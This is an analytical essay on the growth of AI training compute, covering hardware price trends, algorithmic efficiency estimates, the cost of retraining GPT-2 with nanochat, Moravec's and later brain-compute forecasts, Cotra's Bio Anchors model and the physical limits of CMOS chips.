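Cheaper hardware mattered more over the whole period since LeCun's zip-code experiment. Training Grok 4 took about 8 × 10¹⁵ times as many operations as the 64 billion in that three-day run. Peak speed per inflation-adjusted dollar rose about 600 million-fold from the Sun-4/260 to an H100 server using its 16-bit matrix units. That rise, which includes the gain from using shorter numbers, accounts for 55% of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster in 2005 could reasonably have used hardware prices to estimate the compute available to AI, but since 2010 that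 method has left out most of the growth.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods also let developers get more from the same compute. Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given error in language modelling had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying this by fivefold annual growth in training compute gives 14-fold annual growth in "effective compute", the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. Cheaper hardware supplies only about 15% of that growth.

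Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT challenged this way of counting in their 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The MIT researchers removed important innovations one at a time from small models and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, the two gains come to less than 100-fold, which leaves more than 99% of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained.

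They found most of it in a single change, the replacement of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads tokens one after another, by the transformers behind today's language models. The two had different exponents in their scaling laws, so the transformer's advantage was small in small models and grew with compute. If an old method's error above the floor falls as compute^(−*a*) and a new one's as compute^(−*b*), the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed grows as

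saving ∝ compute^(*b*/*a* − 1)

With exponents of 0.10 and 0.12, for example, the saving grows as compute^0.2, so the same invention is 6.3 times as valuable to a developer who uses 10,000 times more compute. Gundlach's team included effects like this and could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold.

The result makes it harder to separate progress due to hardware from progress due to ideas, because part of the transformer's measured gain would not have existed if developers had kept training small models. An efficiency figure from the largest systems therefore probably overstates what a university group with a few GPUs has gained. The cost of training the same small model again offers a way to check this.

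### The cost of retraining GPT-2

In January 2026 Karpathy announced that a model trained with nanochat, his program for building a small chatbot from scratch, had matched GPT-2. According to his comparison, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI's 2019 training run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Karpathy's took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost of matching GPT-2 therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year, while the largest training runs kept getting more expensive.

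The nanochat project uses a model's combined score on 22 tests to decide whether it is "GPT-2 grade". OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and Karpathy's model scored 0.2585, but the two may differ in ways those tests don't measure.

Karpathy gives no breakdown, but one can make an approximate one from

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per dollar × share of peak achieved)

Eight H100s can do at most 8.7 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations in 3.04 hours. Training GPT-2 took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so better methods reduced the arithmetic at least 11-fold. If the H100s ran at a typical 40% of their peak, the reduction was about 29-fold.

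The remaining 20-fold gain is in the price of each useful operation, and dividing it between hardware and software depends on a detail. Karpathy describes the 32 processors as chips, but $8 an hour was Google's price for a board of four TPU v3 chips. Each chip had a peak of 123 TFLOP/s. The table takes GPT-2's training compute as 10²¹ and works out both cases:

| Source of the saving | If OpenAI used 32 chips | If OpenAI used 32 boards |
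|---|---|---|
| Hardware: more peak speed per dollar of rent | 21× | 5.4× |
| Software: larger share of peak achieved | 0.95× | 3.8× |
| Method: fewer operations needed | 29× | 29× |
| Total | 590× | 590× |

The second column is more plausible, because with only 32 chips OpenAI would have needed to reach at least 42% of peak with 2019 software, which would be good even now. If the second column is right, hardware supplied about a quarter of the saving in logarithmic terms, software a fifth, and method a little over half. "Method" here covers the design of the network, the way training adjusts it, and probably better-chosen training text. Some of the saving may also come from the fact that OpenAI had no reason to reach this particular score as cheaply as possible.

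A 29-fold reduction over seven years is 1.6-fold a year, well below the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated. A lower rate is expected if Gundlach's team is right, because GPT-2 was small and already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the change that mattered most. But this is only one model, and the estimate would rise if GPT-2 took more than 10²¹ operations to train.

The three causes aren't always easy to separate. Mintlify, which hosts a copy of the project's documentation, lists two faster runs from the following week. The first used a larger model, trained it on relatively less text and did some of the arithmetic at 8 bits, which cut the time to 2.91 hours. The second processed about a million tokens before each parameter update and took 2.76 hours. The chips were the same, so the shorter times look like progress in method and software, but 8-bit training depends on circuits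 that Nvidia had added to the H100 and that the TPU v3 lacked.

Higher rental prices can offset some of these gains. The 2.76-hour run costs $66 at $3 per GPU-hour and $99 at the $4.50 that Nebius began charging in October 2026. On interruptible rentals, it cost around $20 at early-2026 prices.

### Whether compute deserves the credit

Published models trained with more compute are usually more capable. But a company that can buy 100,000 chips can also hire the best researchers and license more text, so talent and data may explain much of this correlation. Chinchilla, for example, got better results than an earlier model with about the same compute, and nanochat matched an old result with far less.

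Experiments that deliberately vary compute answer part of this objection. In a scaling-law study, one team trains a series of models with increasing compute, using the same method and text collection, and the error still falls as predicted. The chess tests and Cireşan's work also changed the amount of computing while keeping most other things fixed. Stockfish lost strength each time its computer slowed down, and Cireşan succeeded with an old training method on a fast GPU. These experiments show that compute has an effect of its own, but they don't measure what share of a decade's progress it explains, because methods also changed during that time.

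Compute also helps researchers find better methods. This takes many trials, as it did for Stockfish's programmers, and some ideas show their advantages only at large scale. Some of what analysts record as algorithmic progress is therefore a delayed effect of better hardware. Talent also matters, because someone has to choose which trials to run.

Douglas and Verstyuk tried to weigh people against machines with a formula that economists use for factories:

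output = *A* × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Output here means AI papers, patents or performance on tests, and *A* is a constant. Ten times the computing with the same number of researchers multiplies output by 1.58, while ten times the researchers with the same computing multiplies it by 6.3. If computing doubles every two years, its contribution to output doubles every ten years. Papers and patents grew at about that rate over five decades.

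The exponents come from the US research and development industry as a whole, where pay accounts for about 80% of the value produced. They were not fitted to the AI data, which makes the formula's agreement with the long record more impressive. But they may not suit a leading AI company, which probably spends much more on computing than on staff. The same reasoning would then give computing a larger exponent. The formula also fits recent progress on tests less well. Those scores doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, perhaps because AI was taking a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

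Recent evidence from inside the laboratories also doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of other inputs. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend on its internal capability index, and Decrypt reported that the company credited more compute and organizational investment. The company knows what went into the model, but the two inputs rose together and it gave no way to tell how much each contributed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from using AI in the company's own research, although AI had automated some parts of the work.

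But within two months, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless most of the help came after the October assessment, or he was counting help with individual tasks that had not yet sped up the whole process.

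The case for such an effect is stronger at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a wide interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic was also adding compute quickly.

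If that finding holds, computing and researchers are no longer fully separate inputs in Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, because AI systems that do research run on chips. If AI did all the research and the amount of AI labor grew in proportion to computing, the two exponents would add up to one, and ten times the computing would give ten times the output instead of 58% more. People still direct most of the work, so the actual gain today lies between those two figures, but nobody has measured it well enough to say where.

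## Moravec's argument from cheap hardware to human-level AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast AI from the price of computers. His best-known forecast, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), rests on three premises. A computer needs about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to match a human brain. Machines costing about $1,000 will reach that speed in the 2020s. AI programs improve as fast as researchers get better hardware, so the software should not lag far behind.

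Moravec expected the hardware for human-level AI to arrive in the 2020s, but he thought machines would take until about the middle of the century to master the hardest human skills, which he took to be moving around, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people.

### From the retina to the brain

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understand it fairly well and because he knew what similar work cost in robot vision. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output, each reporting edges or motion in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so the retina's work comes to

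1 million patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up his estimate for the retina by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. This is only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec accepted was probably too few to simulate one. His estimate assumes that efficient programs can get the same results as groups of about a thousand neurons without copying how they work.

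Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and Stockfish later reached Kasparov's level at about 70 MIPS. Applying the same fraction to Stockfish would put the whole brain at about 2,000 MIPS.

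The retina estimate is also questionable because the retina does more than detect edges and motion, as Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* It also adapts to changes in light, anticipates where a moving object is going and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though Carlsmith suspects that they use much more arithmetic than the task requires.

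The scaling factor is uncertain too. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith cites an estimate of 0.4 grams. At that weight, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and the estimate of the brain's computing power falls to 4 million MIPS. Scaling by the number of neurons gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapses, the connections between neurons, gives 100,000 to 1 million.

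In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg preferred to scale from the retina to the whole brain by neuron count rather than volume. He concluded that Moravec's figure for the brain's computing requirement was 10 to 100 times too low, but his arithmetic implies that it was too high, since a smaller scaling factor lowers the estimate. Moravec answered that volume was the better guide, because one large neuron with thousands of synapses may do the work of dozens of small ones. He conceded that the retina could be more or less computationally dense than the rest of the brain.

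### Rival estimates

Most other estimates count events at synapses. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he halved the requirement to 10¹⁶ but kept the same year.

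Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counted how often signals actually arrive at synapses:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low signal rate is the main difference from Kurzweil, who assumed every connection was active 200 times a second. The upper end of 100 FLOP per signal allows for learning and for complications in how synapses work. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

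Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares estimating the computing power needed to match the brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count gives a number of bricks that is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. The full report applies the same method to a chip to show how large the overestimate could be. An Nvidia V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors switching about 10⁹ times a second. An observer who didn't know how it worked, and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick, would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do.

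Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and warns that this could be off by a factor of ten either way. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.7 × 10¹⁸. Copying the brain's biology in detail would take even more. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of simplified neurons and 10²⁵ for a simulation that includes the cells' chemistry.

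Carlsmith's range alone spans a factor of 10,000, or 13 doublings. If doublings keep taking 1.4 to 1.8 years, as they have for the past 35 years, the low end will become affordable about two decades before the high end. This kind of forecast can therefore narrow the date to a generation, but hardly to a decade.

### Instructions and floating-point operations

Moravec counted instructions, which can't be converted into FLOPs at a fixed rate. An instruction may add two numbers with fractional parts, which is a FLOP, but it may instead fetch a number from memory or jump to another part of the program, which is not. A single matrix instruction on a GPU can perform hundreds of FLOPs. Sandberg complained that MIPS also depend heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec replied that for recent machines he converted scores on several standard tests to MIPS at fixed rates (40 MIPS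 per point on the 1995 version of SPEC, for example), and that the results usually agreed to within a factor of two.

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers:

MFLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

The formula converts 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 0.3 FLOP per instruction. It can be far off for any one machine. For a 66 MHz 486, assuming about 46 MIPS, it predicts about 70 MFLOP/s, but Dongarra measured 2.4 MFLOP/s. It is still reasonable to treat 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s as a lenient reading of Moravec's target and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a strict one.

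### The chart of 150 machines

For the second premise, Moravec plotted MIPS per $1,000 for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Steady exponential growth would form a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but the points curve upward. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) interprets this as a sign that innovation was accelerating. In a summary of the same book chapter, *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. Kurzweil's similar chart is not independent support, because its source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, includes Moravec's data.

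A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take about 20 doublings. Doubling every year would have reached that level in 2017, every 18 months in 2027, and every two years in 2037. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s therefore didn't depend on the rapid pace of the late 1990s continuing, and that pace did slow. At the rate measured since 1990, the 20 doublings end between 2025 and 2033.

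By 2009 Moravec thought progress had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found that prices in 2015 still matched Moravec's original chart.

### What $1,000 bought in 2025 and 2026

The next table compares the forecast with hardware at peak speed. The server prices are Hashrate Index's 2026 asking prices per GPU. The gaming card's price is Nvidia's launch price from January 2025 and doesn't include the rest of the PC.

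| Hardware | Price | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Share of 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in a server, ordinary cores | $40,555 | 32-bit | 1.7 trillion | 2% |
| H100 in a server, matrix units | $40,555 | 16-bit | 24 trillion | 24% |
| RTX 5090 gaming card, ordinary cores | $1,999 | 32-bit | 52 trillion | 52% |
| B300 in a server, matrix units | $68,035 | 8-bit | 66 trillion | 66% |
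| B300 in a server, matrix units | $68,035 | 4-bit | 206 trillion | 206% |

Moravec wrote in 1997, when $1,000 was worth about as much as $2,000 in 2025. Adjusting for that doubles every share in the table, which puts the gaming card at almost exactly 10¹⁴ operations per second. His forecast of arithmetic speed came true about when he said it would, even without counting calculations that use very short numbers.

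The prediction came true only for graphics processors, though. Moravec had in mind general-purpose computers, which could run any program at their rated speed. Even at four instructions per clock cycle in each of its six cores, the 2024 desktop PC would reach only about 91,000 MIPS, roughly a thousandth of his target. Neural networks suit GPUs, but Moravec did not expect such networks to be the best way to control a robot.

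Moravec's memory forecast failed. He assumed that each synapse stores about one byte, which makes 100 million megabytes for the brain, and he expected cheap machines to have that much because computers had always come with about one megabyte per MIPS. But 100 million megabytes of memory cost about $1.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, and $300,000 even at the low prices of 2020. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes. The shortfall has mattered less than Moravec would have expected, since a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter needs only a hundredth of the memory he estimated for the brain.

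### AI Impacts' check in 2015

Grace asked what it would cost to run a brain's worth of computing for an hour. At her price of about $10⁻¹³ an hour for each FLOP/s, the computing Moravec thought would match a brain cost $3 an hour in 2015, much less than a person's wages. The table applies the same price to other estimates of the brain's computing power and compares the results with the cost of renting H100s at $2.80 an hour each in March 2026, assuming they run at peak 16-bit speed.

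| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour, 2015 | Cost per hour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as converted by Grace | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 8 cents |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | $100 | $2.80 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $28 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simplified neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $2,800 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | $28 billion |

The cost of computing fell about 35-fold in 11 years. Grace had expected it to fall tenfold every four years, or more than 500-fold over the same period. Most of the actual fall came from 16-bit matrix units. At 32 bits, computing on a rented H100 is only 2.4 times cheaper than the 2015 price.

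Grace also thought Moravec's price limit of $1,000 was far too low. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour. A machine that does work worth $50 an hour, day and night for three years, is worth about $1 million, so a company should build a human-level AI as soon as the hardware costs that much. Raising the limit to $1 million brings Moravec's date forward by a bit over a decade, to before 2015. If his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, Grace wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Human-level AI did not exist in 2015, so either matching the brain takes much more computing than Moravec thought, or sufficient hardware alone does not produce human-level AI.

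### One MIPS for thirty years

Moravec needed the third premise to explain why AI had made so little progress if hardware was improving so fast. His answer was that AI researchers hadn't received the improvement. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, because funding per researcher fell as quickly as computing got cheaper:

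| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Each researcher got a computer to themselves instead of sharing one, but individual programs ran no faster. By 1990 there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, so programs began to run faster as hardware improved. Researchers' machines reached about 10 MIPS in 1993, more than 100 in 1997 and, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, 1,000 in 2000, which is ten doublings in the ten years from 1990.

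Moravec matched these speeds to what programs could do. A robot with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs that read printed text used hand-coded rules at 10 MIPS and could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS. Chess programs were the main exception to the stall, improving steadily throughout it because computer companies lent their fastest machines to run them.

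In the same commentary, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if the speed of each researcher's computer sets the pace, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec partly agreed. Giving all the equipment to 1% of laboratories would have made each program 100 times as fast, which he estimated was worth about seven years of progress, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. He also admitted that a handful of researchers could not do enough trial and error, so the supply of researchers limits progress too, as it does in Douglas and Verstyuk's formula.

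Hanson also objected that Moravec took his examples from chess, vision and speech, fields that many AI researchers avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec had given no evidence that faster machines helped there. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". This concedes much of Hanson's point, since a faster processor doesn't supply the knowledge. The eventual answer to Hanson was that computing power could be used to extract knowledge from text through training, but neither he nor Moravec said so in 1998.

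The stall may depend partly on which programs one counts. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of milestone systems doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. At that rate, compute grows 140,000-fold in 30 years, about the same as Moravec's figure for computers in general. The leading systems may therefore have kept up with hardware while the typical laboratory did not. But the data include only 19 systems from that period, so the trend could hide a long pause.

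John McCarthy had rejected the whole approach much earlier, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a response to Moravec's first paper on the subject, which called for a million-fold increase in processing power. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and thought existing machines might be enough with the right programs. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase, a concession that has held up better than the rest of his response.

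### Running a mind and training one

All the brain estimates above are for the computing speed needed to run a mind that has already been trained. Training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected manufacturers to train robots on factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results into every machine. AI companies now work in roughly this way, but on a larger scale than he expected. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as his estimate for the human brain would do 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would have taken that computer about 160 years.

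Running a modern language model, however, takes less arithmetic than Moravec estimated. At 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion active parameters does 6 × 10¹² operations per second, about a seventeenth of his figure. The computing power he estimated is therefore enough to run a language model, but his estimate was no use for predicting when anyone could create one.

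The gap also remains when training compute is compared with human learning. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. The largest training runs have used several hundred times as many without producing a system that can do everything an adult can.

### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added training compute to the forecast in 2020. Her model, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, roughly one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based this estimate on several reference points from biology, including the computing in the human brain and all the computing that evolution did to produce it, and weighted them by plausibility. The model then uses trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithmic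 efficiency to project how much training compute a developer will be able to afford. The forecast is the first year when a developer can afford the required amount.

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains Cotra's model and contrasts its numbers with Moravec's. Cotra estimated that running a human-level program would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, not wildly different from Moravec's figure, but that training it would take around 10³³ operations. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best guess as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050. Her median moved to 2090 under less favourable assumptions and to 2040 under more favourable ones.

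In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the chance of transformative AI to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and partly because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative. In 2023, Tom Davidson accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports John Crox's later comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's models with measured trends. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close. The biggest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved about 3-fold a year rather than the expected 1.3-fold. Cotra had based her estimate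 mainly on a study of image classifiers, and had warned that she had researched this part of the model least.

A simple calculation shows why the error matters so much. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, so reaching 10³³ requires a ten-billion-fold increase:

years needed = log(10¹⁰) ÷ log(growth per year)

At 3.6-fold a year, that takes 18 years and ends in 2038. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes just under 10 years and ends around 2030, the same date Crox got from Davidson's model with the corrected trends. Cotra's own median was later because she also gave weight to more demanding requirements. The hardware trend, Moravec's entire argument, was one of the parts of the model that were nearly right, but the forecast was still about 20 years too late by Alexander's estimate.

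The corrected date depends on the 3-fold rate for algorithms, and Gundlach's work gives reason to doubt that any single rate applies to models of every size. Yudkowsky raises the more basic objection that a brain and a computer may need very different amounts of computing for the same ability, so the biological reference points are of little use. Alexander defends the model by arguing that the more extreme reference points roughly cancel out and that the result hardly changes when only the human brain remains. That stability doesn't show that the brain is the right reference point.

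Some modellers still start from estimates of the brain's computing power. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, starts from Carlsmith's figure to estimate the computing power needed to run the hardest tasks. It then raises the figure by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient, and allows for a further 100-fold error in either direction. Others have switched to measuring AI directly. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) bases its forecast on the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete and uses no estimate of the brain.

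### The right date for the wrong reason

By late 2026 the best AI systems could talk sensibly about almost any subject, prove hard theorems and often finish software projects that take a skilled person a day or more. They could not yet do everything people do, and physical skills lagged furthest behind, as Moravec had predicted. His timetable looks good so far. The hardware arrived in the 2020s, machines have passed people at many kinds of mental work, and the deadline for the rest is more than 20 years away. In 1998 many AI researchers expected human-level AI to take centuries.

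Yet the same method had already failed once. In an earlier version of the argument, Moravec estimated the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and projected that a computer would reach that speed by 2010. Alexander notes that one did so in 2008, and no human-level AI followed. By Grace's calculation, enough hardware was also available at a reasonable price by 2015. If reaching the brain's speed produced intelligence, human-level AI should have appeared at one of those points. A forecaster who keeps raising the required speed or lowering the acceptable price will eventually name the right decade, even if the method is unsound.

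The third premise is easier to defend in a weaker form, that more computing makes AI more capable. Moravec was right that as machines got faster, programs would learn more and programmers would write less by hand. But he thought AI would wait for cheap computers, because nobody would tie up "a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to imitate one person when there were already millions of people. Another commentator argued that spending twenty million dollars this way would be worthwhile, if only to prove it was possible. Moravec replied that it would cost hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay off.

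At H100 server prices, the roughly 500,000 GPUs that xAI was using in 2026 would cost about $20 billion, a thousand times as much as Moravec's supercomputer. Companies were willing to spend far more than he expected because they could copy one trained model to millions of customers, the same economy of scale he had described for robots. The home computer he was waiting for, which does 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 160,000 years to train Grok 4.

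## How long the trend can continue

Moravec's hardware forecast held up because computing kept getting cheaper for nearly thirty years after he made it. If that continued at recent rates, computing would reach the physical limits researchers have estimated for today's kind of chip in about another thirty years. Some past sources of improvement will run out much sooner.

### What is left of each source of speed

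Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes its pessimistic case from the chip industry's 2022 roadmap, in which the spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If height and width shrink equally, a given area will then hold (48 ÷ 38)², or 1.6 times, as many transistors, whereas doubling every two years would have given about 180 times as many. The paper's optimistic case is a spacing of 2.5 nanometres, because a transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, and the gate can't be narrower than one repeating unit of the silicon crystal, about 0.5 nanometres. Nobody knows how to mass-produce transistors that small. Stacking transistors in layers would also raise density, but it would concentrate more heat in the same area.

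Chips can't get much larger either. The machine that prints the circuit pattern covers at most about 860 square millimetres in one step, and the H100 already measures 814. Nvidia therefore joins two full-size chips in each Blackwell package. For Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, it planned to join four, with a combined speed of 100,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits and 1 TB of memory, according to notes kept by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reports that the company cut the design to two chips in mid-2026 because of manufacturing concerns. This halves the speed of each package. Joining chips does little for speed per dollar, since the customer pays for every chip. It saves money mainly when a designer splits a large chip into smaller ones, because a single defect then ruins less silicon.

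Shortening the numbers that chips compute with has been the largest single factor in Nvidia's gains since 2012, but little further gain is possible. Designers can halve the length only twice more from 4 bits, to 2 bits and then 1. Each halving usually doubles speed, so the two together would make chips four times faster, and only for models that still work at such low precision.

Specialization leaves more room for improvement. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and completes about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of those 148,000, about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A 16-bit multiplier alone needs about 4,800, so the chip uses roughly ten times as many. Much of this overhead lets the chip run many kinds of programs, so designers can probably recover only part of the factor of ten, and they risk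 AI methods changing before the chip is finished.

### Energy per operation

A chip's speed is also the product of two other quantities:

speed = power × operations per joule

Cooling limits a chip's power, and the electricity supply limits a data centre's, so in the long run most growth in computing power has to come from more operations per joule, the energy one watt delivers in a second. The 700-watt H100 does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its peak.

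Koomey's law is the observation that computing speed per watt doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, a gain of about 100-fold per decade. After 2000, around the time supply voltages stopped falling, each doubling took 2.7 years, a gain of 13-fold per decade. GPUs have improved at the slower rate in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, their speed per watt has doubled every 1.57 years in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, but that includes a one-time gain from the introduction of Tensor Cores.

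The best-known physical limit is Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses 250 million times as much energy for one 16-bit operation. No ordinary chip could get close to this minimum, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its switches and each operation takes many switches.

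Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical limit for today's CMOS chips by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer minimum, for reliability |
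| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors and a tenth of them switch; the worst case has all of them switching and tenfold overhead |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 20 pF | 200 pF | today's value is 200 and has not fallen since 2007 |
| Length of wire per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | five times the gate spacing |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | about 0.7 V today |

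They assumed one wire per switch, left out leakage because they found it negligible, and sampled combinations of these values at random. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

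A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. If efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2034. If it doubled every 2.7 years, they would reach it around 2043. There may be somewhat more room for improvement at 4 bits, because real chips gain much less from shorter numbers than the square rule implies. The B300's peak of 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 1,100 watts is 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per joule, or 1/370 of the estimated limit.

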